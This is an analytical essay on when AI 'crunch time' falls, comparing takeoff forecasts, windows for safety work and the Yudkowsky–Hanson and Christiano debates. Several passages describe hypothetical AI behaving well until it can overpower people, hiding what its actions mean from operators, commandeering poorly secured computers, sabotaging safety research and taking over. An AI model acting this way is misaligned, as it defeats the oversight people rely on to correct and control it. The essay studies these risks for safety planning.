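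The forecaster gave a wider range of one to five years for the period when AI is plainly the biggest thing happening in the world and people can still act. Because of this uncertainty, the forecaster also warned against desperate measures that would do harm if the window turned out to be long.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Several of the dates in the update's scenarios have now passed. The central scenario had the leading AI companies' revenue growing three- to tenfold in 2025. In early 2026 the same forecaster estimated in *METR Time Horizons* that AI companies' revenue was growing about tenfold a year, at the top of that range. Effective compute was also growing about tenfold, slightly below the twelvefold in the update.

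The prediction about agents was modest. Early ones would start to work, and people in the technology industry would commonly let AI read their email and draft replies. By the turn of the year, the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an engineer around five hours. The length of task that AI could handle had been doubling every three and a half months, twice as fast as METR's earlier trend. The forecaster expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies had used up the easy gains from one new training method. Redwood Research had also expected slower progress in 2026, but later predicted that it would be decidedly faster than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research.

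The forecaster predicted that most of society would wake up in 2026, with investment surging, the public becoming more concerned and regulators paying closer attention. Investment is the easiest of these to check. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, faster than the 2.5-fold growth assumed in the update. These sums cover far more than the largest training run, which is what the model tracks, but investors are behaving much as Davidson expected after wake-up.

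The definition refers to both investors and the public, and the public's awareness is harder to judge because the prediction named no poll, law or other measure of it. The July petition by employees of AI companies shows concern among people who build the technology, which is poor evidence of what everyone else has noticed.

One spending forecast in the central scenario already looks too low. It had companies training their best models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, but the forecaster later agreed with a reader that the real ones would very likely cost more. This error may have little effect on the rest of the model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. If a single training run takes only about 5 percent of the budget, a company can build much bigger data centres than the scenario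 allowed without training much bigger models.

The two outer scenarios have fared worse than the central one. The aggressive scenario had AI able to do every task by the end of 2026, but in August OpenAI's research still depended on its staff. The conservative scenario had no significant acceleration of AI research until the early 2030s, yet by 2026 Cotra was describing a dramatic acceleration at Anthropic. The central scenario has not been ruled out, though its boldest claims concern 2027 and 2028.

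### Lags, lumps and late notice

Davidson listed several ways the model could mislead. The most relevant to the window's length is the lag between AI becoming able to do a task and people using it for that task. In the model, this lag is short for research tasks. If laboratories took a year or two to change how they worked, the feedback would arrive late and the window would be longer. Davidson expected short lags in AI research because its users build the tools themselves and face few regulators or wary customers.

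A related simplification is that the simulated companies seem to apply each new algorithm to their largest model at once, while real ones train for months and then release. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought this mattered most for fast takeoffs. Growth can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between a discovery and its use shrinks towards zero. If every improvement needs a three-month training run before the improved AI can help find the next one, there can be at most four rounds of improvement a year, however clever the AI becomes. Davidson had allowed for some delays by choosing a smaller gap, but the reviewer doubted that this was an adequate substitute for modelling them, because a smaller gap speeds up the whole crossing, whereas a fixed delay limits its final stage.

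Automation may also advance in sudden jumps. The model treats AI's ability as one quantity that rises smoothly with effective compute, with each extra order of magnitude allowing AI to do more tasks. In practice, a single advance could make a third of all office work automatable after two years of little change. The forecaster granted this but saw no reason to build any particular breakthrough or plateau into the model, and regarded the smooth curve as an approximation to whatever jumps occur. A large enough jump would still eliminate the window. If going from 1 percent of tasks to 100 percent took one order of magnitude instead of six, society would have almost no time between seeing AI's first economic effects and facing AI that could do everything. Davidson gave about a 6 percent chance to a jump near the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

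Physical limits could lengthen the window instead. The forecaster expected energy to seriously constrain training runs of around 10²⁹ operations. Chips, data and communication inside data centres would become constraints at ten to a hundred times that size, mostly after 2030. The central scenario comes close to the energy limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those of 2028 would be about 730 times as efficient as those of 2022, the update's base year. A company would then need nearly 3 × 10²⁹ ordinary operations to reach the finishing line. The scenario gets there on time with fewer operations only if AI improves the algorithms faster than people have. The model also leaves out any political decision to slow down.

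Society may notice later than this definition assumes. In the model, wake-up occurs when AI reaches a certain level of ability, but the public mostly sees what AI has already changed. Davidson thought that, if AI remained under human control, its use would take around ten years to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, even though the ability might arrive in three. He gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it became able to disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, the same share at which the world wakes up in the model. In that case, anyone who waited to see AI's effects on the economy before acting would have missed the whole window.

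## Definitions based on where safety work and influence are concentrated

Several writers define crunch time by what people can achieve in it, because milestones of AI ability only indirectly show when action will make the most difference. In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman places crunch time shortly before companies deploy "critical models", roughly those that could cause a catastrophe if they were unsafe. He then considers what would make a month of work during that period more or less valuable than a month of work earlier.

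Several changes favour late work. AI will be better at helping with safety research, and researchers will have a clearer idea of what the dangerous models look like. Companies will be able to spend the extra resources needed to make a particular model safe (the "alignment tax"), which they can't do for a model that doesn't exist yet. Governments may be trying to act. But the field will also be more crowded, so each person will have a smaller share of the influence, and the world may be changing too fast for careful plans. Many of the advantages also depend on people realising that transformative AI is near. Stein-Perlman concludes that time in this period is, roughly speaking, more valuable than time before it, but that the size of the difference is unclear even for particular goals.

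Deployment is an imprecise end point for the critical period because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that the first real but containable losses of control over AI, in 2026, all began with internal use. A definition that ends the period at public release could therefore set the end too late.

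The period of greatest influence also depends on who is acting. Hadshar defines crunch time as a concentrated period of important decisions that people can still influence, so it could come at different times for officials in Washington and engineers at an AI company. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) roughly estimates such differences by comparing scenarios in which full automation of AI research arrives by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy within one scenario. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

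Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do that. For funders, it favours the later scenario, which leaves time to build organisations and probably gives them a longer period in which money can buy controlled AI labour. Forethought is comparing scenarios, but the same reasoning applies to different months within a single scenario. An adviser trusted by a company's managers may matter most before they settle their plans, while a funder may matter most once AI researchers can be hired.

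### The point of no return

Kokotajlo urged people in 2020 to plan around the point of no return, partly with career choices in mind. A student who expects a takeover in 2035 might start a six-year degree in 2027. If the chance to prevent the takeover disappears in 2031, the student will finish in 2033, two years too late.

He described several ways people could lose that chance while they still appeared to be in charge. A company might have a superhuman system safely contained but no idea how to align it, while rivals were about to build their own and there was no time to convince them of the danger. Much weaker AI might earn so much money that slowing down became politically impossible. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could get governments to take the risk seriously.

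In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo defined the "crucial period" as the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return that AI causes. If there are several such points, the crucial period can be the sum of the periods before them. He argued that it may end before economic growth speeds up, because growth and political power may require different abilities. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace many office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Faster growth also requires new products and factories, whereas an unaligned AI might only need to persuade officials that its safety training had worked, which many respected people might already be telling them.

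Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison. In a later review of the essay, he still thought the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated. His scenarios make a good case that the two events can be years apart. They are weaker evidence about which will come first, since a list of possible routes doesn't show how likely each one is.

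A critic on LessWrong doubted that there would be an identifiable point. Unlike a takeover, which has a definite date, a loss of influence depends on which alternatives one imagines people choosing. One could say that humanity lost some of its chance when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point comes when most of that influence is gone. This makes the term usable for planning, but people who apply it in different years start from different baselines and may arrive at different dates.

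Pistillo and colleagues describe an event that would be easier to observe, the completion of "Handoff", when AI agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Companies are handing over execution and review faster than decisions. By Anthropic's figures, AI led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, but people still made the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect to complete Handoff in 2027 or 2028.

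*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) supports a similar endpoint for human safety work. If people fully automate alignment research, the last alignment work they do is building the last automated researcher. After that, the system is either aligned or it isn't, unless it can faithfully simulate human beings and so keep getting something like human input. Complete handoff isn't the same as the point of no return, because managers who noticed a problem might be able to take the work back, and politics could cause a point of no return years before any handoff.

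### The safety tax and the most dangerous level of ability

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed looking for the level of AI ability at which staying safe requires the most investment. The writer uses "safety tax" to mean how much people have to invest in safety at each level of a technology's power. For most technologies, this tax depends little on what the technology can do, since better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research. AI can do safety research, capability research and perhaps diplomacy, so the order in which it learns them affects both the size of the tax and people's ability to meet it.

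The writer expects the tax to be low for roughly human-level AI, which would struggle to build an independent power base or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It could try to steer an existing company from within, but the company would have far more hard power and could be watching for such attempts. The tax should be low again for very strong superintelligence, because by then researchers, human or artificial, will probably have worked out how to build minds that are safe by construction. The tax would therefore peak at mild to moderate superintelligence.

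Uneven automation makes this middle stretch worse. Before it, all fields advance at roughly human speed and none can get very far ahead. After it, AI can probably automate any field, so progress depends on where people direct computing power. In the middle, AI might already be superhuman at improving AI but still mediocre at making it safe. The imbalance could in principle favour safety, but capability research has clearer scores to train AI on and seems to need less philosophical judgment.

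The writer wasn't very confident in this picture. Its final stage is the most speculative because it requires AI that can reason well about questions nobody can test directly. One commenter gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that an aligned superintelligence would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe through philosophical error. If the commenter is right, the tax may stay high for much longer. The fall in the tax also assumes that people get through the middle stage with enough control to do the research.

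If the safety tax peaks around mild superintelligence, as the writer thinks, some capability-based windows end too soon. Mild superintelligence begins at about the level of top-expert-dominating AI, so a window that ends at that milestone ends just as the safety tax nears its peak.

### Carlsmith's zone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, defines a stretch of AI development that he calls the "sweet spot". Two conditions have to hold in it:

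1. AI is capable enough to radically improve people's ability to make AI safe, to judge its risks and to restrain its development, provided they can get it to do this work.
2. AI has no option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

Cotra's plan relies on much the same conditions, but she counts the critical period from when AI automates AI research. Carlsmith's zone could begin earlier, if AI became very useful for safety while human researchers still led AI development. It could also begin later, if AI learned to improve AI long before it could help with anything else. There may be several zones, since AI might be good enough to help negotiators before it can do alignment research.

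Under the second condition, the end of the zone depends on human precautions as well as AI ability. A model that could take over a world of badly defended computers might not be able to once people, or earlier AI, had secured them. Better precautions therefore lengthen the zone even if AI progress doesn't slow down.

How long the period lasts also depends on how fast AI moves through the zone. Suppose, for illustration, that the zone spans a tenfold increase in effective compute. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, AI crosses it in about eleven months. The crossing takes only about five weeks if AI is already doing the research by then and progress, measured in orders of magnitude, is ten times faster.

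Carlsmith calls the next zone the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to. People can still use AI for safety work there, but only if they have made enough progress on its motives. The danger within this zone is greater when a few AI systems could succeed by many easy routes than when thousands would have to cooperate on one difficult plan.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that people will benefit from a sweet spot. AI might become able to help greatly and able to take over at the same time, or it might pass through the sweet spot too quickly. Sabotage or undetected errors might also spoil the AI's safety work. He thinks trying to use AI labour for safety is still worthwhile, since without it human safety researchers would be competing with automated capability research.

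A commenter objected to the essay's picture of one line for AI ability and another for what people can handle safely. The commenter argued that different developers have different lines and that humanity's survival depends on all of them, so a careful company could be well inside the zone while a careless one had already left it. Carlsmith replied that he had considered more complicated versions and chosen a simple one. The objection matters for dating a window, because a single end date would have to be when the first developer leaves the zone.

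### The period in which most of the work gets done

Crunch time can also mean the final stretch in which most safety-relevant work gets done, which is close to Tyre's use of the phrase. If AI does more and more of that work, the stretch can be very short. Suppose AI safety labour doubles every two months for a year. If it amounts to 1 unit in the first two months, it amounts to 2 in the next two, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 63. The last two months contain 32 units, or 51 percent of the year's work. The last four contain 48, or 76 percent. In general, the share that falls in the last k months is

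(1 − 2^(−k/2)) / (1 − 2^(−6)).

If the rate of work doubles steadily, about half of all the work is done in the last doubling time. OpenAI's ratio of AI to human workdays rose from 3.1 in mid-August 2026 to 5.7 in November, which implies a doubling time of three or four months. Those figures cover all of OpenAI's research, so the pace for safety work could be quite different.

The definition works only in hindsight. At the end of month 6 in the example, people have done 7 units of work, 4 of them in the previous two months. More than half of the work so far is recent, as it will be at the end of the year, but 89 percent of the year's work is still to come. As long as the amount of work keeps doubling steadily, every moment looks like the end of crunch time. Any given period's share of the total work also depends on when the growth stops. If it continued for four months past the end of the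 year, the total would reach 255 units, and the two months that had contained half the work would contain an eighth.

The amount of labour is also a poor measure of progress. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* argues that researchers near the end will know more but face severe time pressure, and that adding workers won't speed up the work proportionally. If safety progress grew only with the square root of labour, the last two months of the example would account for a third of the year's progress instead of half.

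The late work may also be harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-made safety research will be harder for people to spot than errors in human research, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand copies check a flawed proof and all miss the same step, all that labour adds very little safety.

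According to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, the claim that most safety work will happen at crunch time depends on an unstated assumption that human and AI contributions add together. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 1,000, doubling the human part raises the total by only about 1 percent. But people may mainly direct and judge the AI's work, in which case human understanding multiplies AI labour, and doubling that understanding doubles the result. Earlier research could then determine how valuable the later work is, even if it takes up a negligible share of the total hours.

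One commenter accepted that supervision would be the bottleneck but thought expertise in a particular problem wouldn't be scarce for long. They favoured early work on ways to oversee AI, such as monitoring its reasoning, because these would let people safely use stronger models on every problem. The reply was that, without more basic science, nobody can measure whether a given method keeps the risk constant. Both sides want early work that makes later AI labour more useful, so neither supports judging early work by its share of the hours.

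A model by the economist Li Gan gives weight to early work for a different reason, because safety knowledge reduces all later danger and so protects more of the period if gained early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates an 18-month takeoff from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, with computing power doubling every six months. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, and using more of it early, lowered the chance to 51 percent. That drop reflects extra safety research as well as its timing. The model also favours early work by assuming that learning depends on safety's share of computing power rather than on the amount. By the end of the takeoff, the same share amounts to eight times as much computation but produces no more knowledge per month.

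### When these windows differ from the capability-based ones

In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, prefers to forecast dated capability milestones and the gaps between them. Larsen objects that looser terms such as "slow takeoff" also imply other claims, for example that people recognize the risk or that alignment is easier. The same objection applies to definitions based on influence, because dating such a window requires assuming what people could have achieved in it. Capability milestones avoid that problem, but they don't show planners whether anything useful is still possible between them.

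The hypothetical timeline used earlier shows how far apart the periods can be. In it, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in month 37 and the point of no return comes in month 39. Suppose also that AI can help greatly with safety from month 30, that it could overpower people from month 36, and that safety labour doubles every two months until the point of no return.

| What marks the window | When it falls |
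|---|---|
| From almost full automation of AI research to superintelligence | Months 33 to 40 |
| AI can help greatly but cannot overpower people | Months 30 to 36 |
| About half of all safety work before the point of no return | Months 37 to 39 |
| Mild to moderate superintelligence, with the highest safety tax | From month 37 to some time after month 40 |

Carlsmith's zone ends before the two months in which half the safety work is done, so most of the safety work in this scenario comes from AI that people could no longer stop if it turned against them. People could change that by moving more computing power to safety before month 36, or by improving their precautions so that the zone lasted longer.

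The definitions agree much more closely if AI becomes useful for safety at the same time as it automates AI research, and if people keep both control and political influence until superintelligence is close. They diverge most when people lose influence early. If AI persuasion tools ended serious debate about AI risk in month 20, Kokotajlo's crucial period would end 13 months before Cotra's window opened.

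## The view that the jump is too sudden to leave a usable window

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and their in-person debate from 2011. In *Foom Update*, Hanson describes foom as a process in which a single computer system starts out weak and under its makers' control, and within days to weeks becomes more capable than all humans and all other computers combined. Nobody could pass a law, hire a team or redirect much AI labour in that time.

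In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". He was more confident that AI would improve too fast for people to follow comfortably. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole world economy, perhaps until it doubled in size every month to every year, without any one system getting far ahead of the others.

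### Why self-improvement might skip the human pace

Yudkowsky illustrates the jump with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further splits each split causes is called k. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. At a k of 0.9994, the count would have levelled off.

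The reaction grew as slowly as it did because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and k was above 1 only if those were counted. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time between rounds matters just as much for AI. If each round of self-improvement makes an AI 10 percent better at improving AI, its ability doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes 22 months if every round needs a three-month training run, but only a week if the AI can rewrite its code and run the new version the next day.

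Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer investments with quick returns. Over a year, an investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. The AI would therefore rewrite its software or rent more computers long before it built a chip factory.

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either peter out or explode. Steady growth at a human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". One commenter objected that the growth rate in his equation, dy/dt = my, can take any value, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky replied to a similar objection that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, just as liveable temperatures are rare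 in the universe.

Another commenter gave the better reply that AI at first improves at a human pace, because people do the early work of improving it and build its parts. This is still largely true, so the case for a jump within weeks depends on AI finding large improvements that need neither new chips nor long training runs.

### A missing insight

One such improvement could be a new idea. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, also from the debate, Yudkowsky defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He expected the most important insight to come when AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. If only one project had the crucial insight, even a seven-day lead might be decisive, because its AI could get through the steepest part of the growth before the runner-up's AI started.

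*AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go gives a program a clear result after every game and needs no laboratory. AI research is more like Go when a task is scored automatically, as in Anthropic's alignment trials with Claude, but much of the research still requires experiments on scarce chips and judgments about what to try.

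Hanson replies that decisive ideas are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small things and that citation counts don't show lumpy progress in any academic field. He also said there that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks far too slow, but his evidence on innovation doesn't depend on it. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would usually come first.

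Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer that AI's usefulness can jump even when the graphs are smooth. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. It was only a modest improvement over competing designs on researchers' graphs, yet AI became far more useful. By their own account, though, the design dates from 2017 and matured in 2022. Five years is plenty of warning, but the same process would take five months if AI did the engineering twelve times as fast.

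### Unused hardware

A new idea would have a more sudden effect if the hardware to exploit it already existed. Yudkowsky notes that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He imagines an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned changes on a thousand processors, but then gets more hardware by taking over poorly secured computers across the internet or renting a great many.

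On his illustrative figures, 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast at improving itself. The fifty years would become five, which is still a long window. For the window to shrink to weeks, the added hardware would also have to push the AI past the point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky thought this could happen but saw very little way to estimate how likely it was.

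AI companies now buy as many chips as they can and keep them busy, so there is less idle hardware for a new method to use than he imagined in 2008. But one training run uses only a small part of a company's computing budget, so a company that discovered a much better training method could put many times more computation into a single run without buying more hardware. A more efficient way of running its AI would also let the same chips run more copies at once. The hardware argument still supports a sudden jump, but one limited by the company's data centres and the time a run takes.

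### A threshold of generality

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Both have the same main brain structures, and the human brain is only three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. If small changes took human ancestors across some threshold, AI might cross one too, and nobody knows where it is. In 2008 Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because the millions of years since humans and chimpanzees split left time for many separate adaptations.

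The main objection is that much of the gap may come from a gain that can happen only once. Humans can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned, so the power of a single human brain only partly explains the Moon landing. AI systems learn from human writing from the start, so Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI. They suggest that the missing piece could instead be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

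Yudkowsky considered the objection in 2013 and replied that people may be only slightly past the communication threshold. AI systems, he argued, could copy themselves and pass on complete skills, as if a thousand Einsteins could read each other's minds. But he acknowledged that gaining the ability to share knowledge at all might matter far more than any later improvement in it.

Model sizes give some evidence against a threshold that depends on size alone. The supplement puts the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about a thousandfold in four years, or roughly five fourfold enlargements in a row, using an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. The models became much more capable, but none gained a lead over its rivals like the one humans gained over other apes. A threshold that depends on memory or continual learning could still lie ahead.

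### Sudden jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend. For example, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from roughly half as effective as the same weight of TNT to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

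| Measure | Result for large, clear jumps |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32 percent |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Average share of total progress that came from them | 14 percent |

In any given decade, an average trend had about a 1 percent chance of such a jump. For a particular level of progress, such as AI that surpasses all human experts, the more relevant figure is how often a technology reached a chosen level by jumping, which was about 14 percent of the time. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked many trends that they suspected had jumps. Neither of the two AI trends they studied, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

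Some jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 they beat the fastest liners by a factor of four. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. Jumps were more common in single product features, such as the size of a ship, than in overall performance. Nuclear weapons, for example, were vastly more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect.

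A jump above a trend can also come with warning. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* pointed out that the atomic bomb depended on scaling up uranium and plutonium production as well as on the physics of a critical mass. People inside the Manhattan Project had years to prepare for the bomb, while the public learned of it when it was used. Similarly, an AI company could have time to prepare for a jump that takes everyone else by surprise.

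### Visible automation and a later jump

Hanson's *Foom Update* said that the latest AI systems at the time did essentially nothing to improve themselves, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. The first point is out of date, since by August 2026 AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. But successive measurements showed AI's share of that work rising, and METR's investigators could examine the change inside the company. This is strong evidence against a jump that begins with no sign that AI is improving AI.

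It is much weaker evidence about what happens next. In 2013, Yudkowsky allowed for a narrow range in which AI makes slow, steady progress at improving itself before it breaks through. Gradualists also expect steady progress, but they expect it to continue. The two views differ about what happens once AI no longer needs people for the remaining work, and nobody has observed that stage. Past trends also give reason not to extend the current one too confidently. Of the 15 trends that had a sharp change in growth rate, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump.

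Yudkowsky was surprised by how far AI improved through more computing power and simple designs, without rewriting itself. He now finds it more plausible that AI could spend some time at impressive levels below superintelligence before any foom begins, though he doubts that this period would help.

### Plans that wait for the window

If the jump comes within days, only safety work finished beforehand can help. A company would need to have already built its alignment and control methods into the system that takes off. A funder holding billions for AI safety labour would have no time to spend the money, and Cotra accepts that her plan would fail.

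Waiting for an obvious signal could fail even if the jump takes longer. Yudkowsky guessed that an intelligence explosion could start from AI less capable than many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Such an AI might be very good at computer science but still poor at persuading people. Anyone waiting for AI to match humans at every mental task would miss the start. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of waiting to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon.

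A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* warned against planning only for the sudden case. Suppose that case is 90 percent likely, and a strategy has a 1 percent chance of making it survivable. The strategy adds 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If it also ruins the other 10 percent of cases, which people would otherwise have survived, it subtracts 10 points. Finishing safety work early is unlikely to do such harm, but a desperate measure that assumes there will be no window might.

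### A first attempt that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't require a sudden jump. People can test alignment methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work on AI that is strong enough to do so, and if they fail, nobody gets to try again. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's supplement, which calls these two sets of conditions "Before" and "After". The decisive test still happens After, even if people get more months of testing Before.

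In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares this to space missions. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates on Mars, so engineers seemed able to correct mistakes. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. AI developers face the same danger if they rely on fixing a system later and the error affects their ability to fix it.

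His example of the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, is even closer to a plan based on crunch time. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, and they planned to move their own troops into place in that time. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than the French expected, and France fell before it could apply the lesson.

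AI poses a further difficulty because the system under test may understand its situation. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a clever thief would return the ten. An AI that can't yet win a fight against humanity may likewise have good reason to behave well until it can.

Critics mostly accept that some attempt will be the first dangerous one. One commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that the disagreement is about how much knowledge from earlier systems carries over, which the analogies can't settle. A commenter on *The Problem*, another statement of the case for extreme danger, thought that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. A failed takeover attempt might also warn people, since an AI that expects stronger rivals to replace it might try even with only a 10 percent chance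 of success.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a more specific reason for hope. In its scenario, 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed, would do 25,000 researcher-years of work in three months, far more than the field has done so far. They could start by aligning a slightly smarter system, a problem closer to the one people face now than aligning a superintelligence. But this assumes that people can already make the first copies trustworthy, and that each later step is small enough for the lessons of the previous one to still apply.

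Yudkowsky's own examples count against the claim that a window of months would be useless. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, just before it reached Mars orbit, but he grants that the probe would have failed much sooner without earlier missions and tests. Preparation improved the odds of an attempt that NASA couldn't repeat. He is pessimistic about AI more because he thinks researchers understand it too poorly for any realistic amount of testing to be enough. He compares the task to asking 1970s engineers for a contagious virus that stops ageing. If he is right, a few months of warning would be useful mainly as a last chance to call off the attempt to build such AI.

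## The view that progress is gradual, and whether that removes a distinct period

Gradualists reject the sudden jump that Yudkowsky expects, but they make two separate claims. Some say that progress is continuous, with each AI system only somewhat better than the one before, while others say that it is slow, so that AI will take decades to change the world. People who hear one claim often assume the other and conclude that crunch time will be comfortably long or won't happen at all.

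Three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect progress to be "continuous, but rapid", with a dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. They say so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for Asterisk in 2025 with two of their best-known critics. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with them, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. No point on the face is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

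Researchers added to the confusion by using "slow takeoff" for years to mean a smooth one. The blogger Raemon criticizes the term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. In a smooth takeoff, AI is useful at every stage and helps to build the next one, whereas in a sharp takeoff it contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon therefore weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time.

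### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the standard argument for continuity in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and have almost as large an impact. So before anyone has AI that can double the world economy in a year, someone will probably have AI that can make it grow by 50 percent. Christiano thought the gap between the two would probably be years, not months or decades. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

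He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general form of the test to history, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000. A second, probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC coincides with the beginnings of agriculture, though records from then are sparse. By this measure even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, and a fast one would have no precedent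 in the last 5,000 years.

Christiano considered the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so a small change in the brain could cause a large change in that ability. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. He accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument.

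In written comments on the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that people can always find a precursor if they look hard enough, but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. The first AlphaFold was a precursor to AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He also imagined an AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from its operators. That AI has a reason to wait, while an AI that can hide everything has a reason to act, and the second might come only hours after the first.

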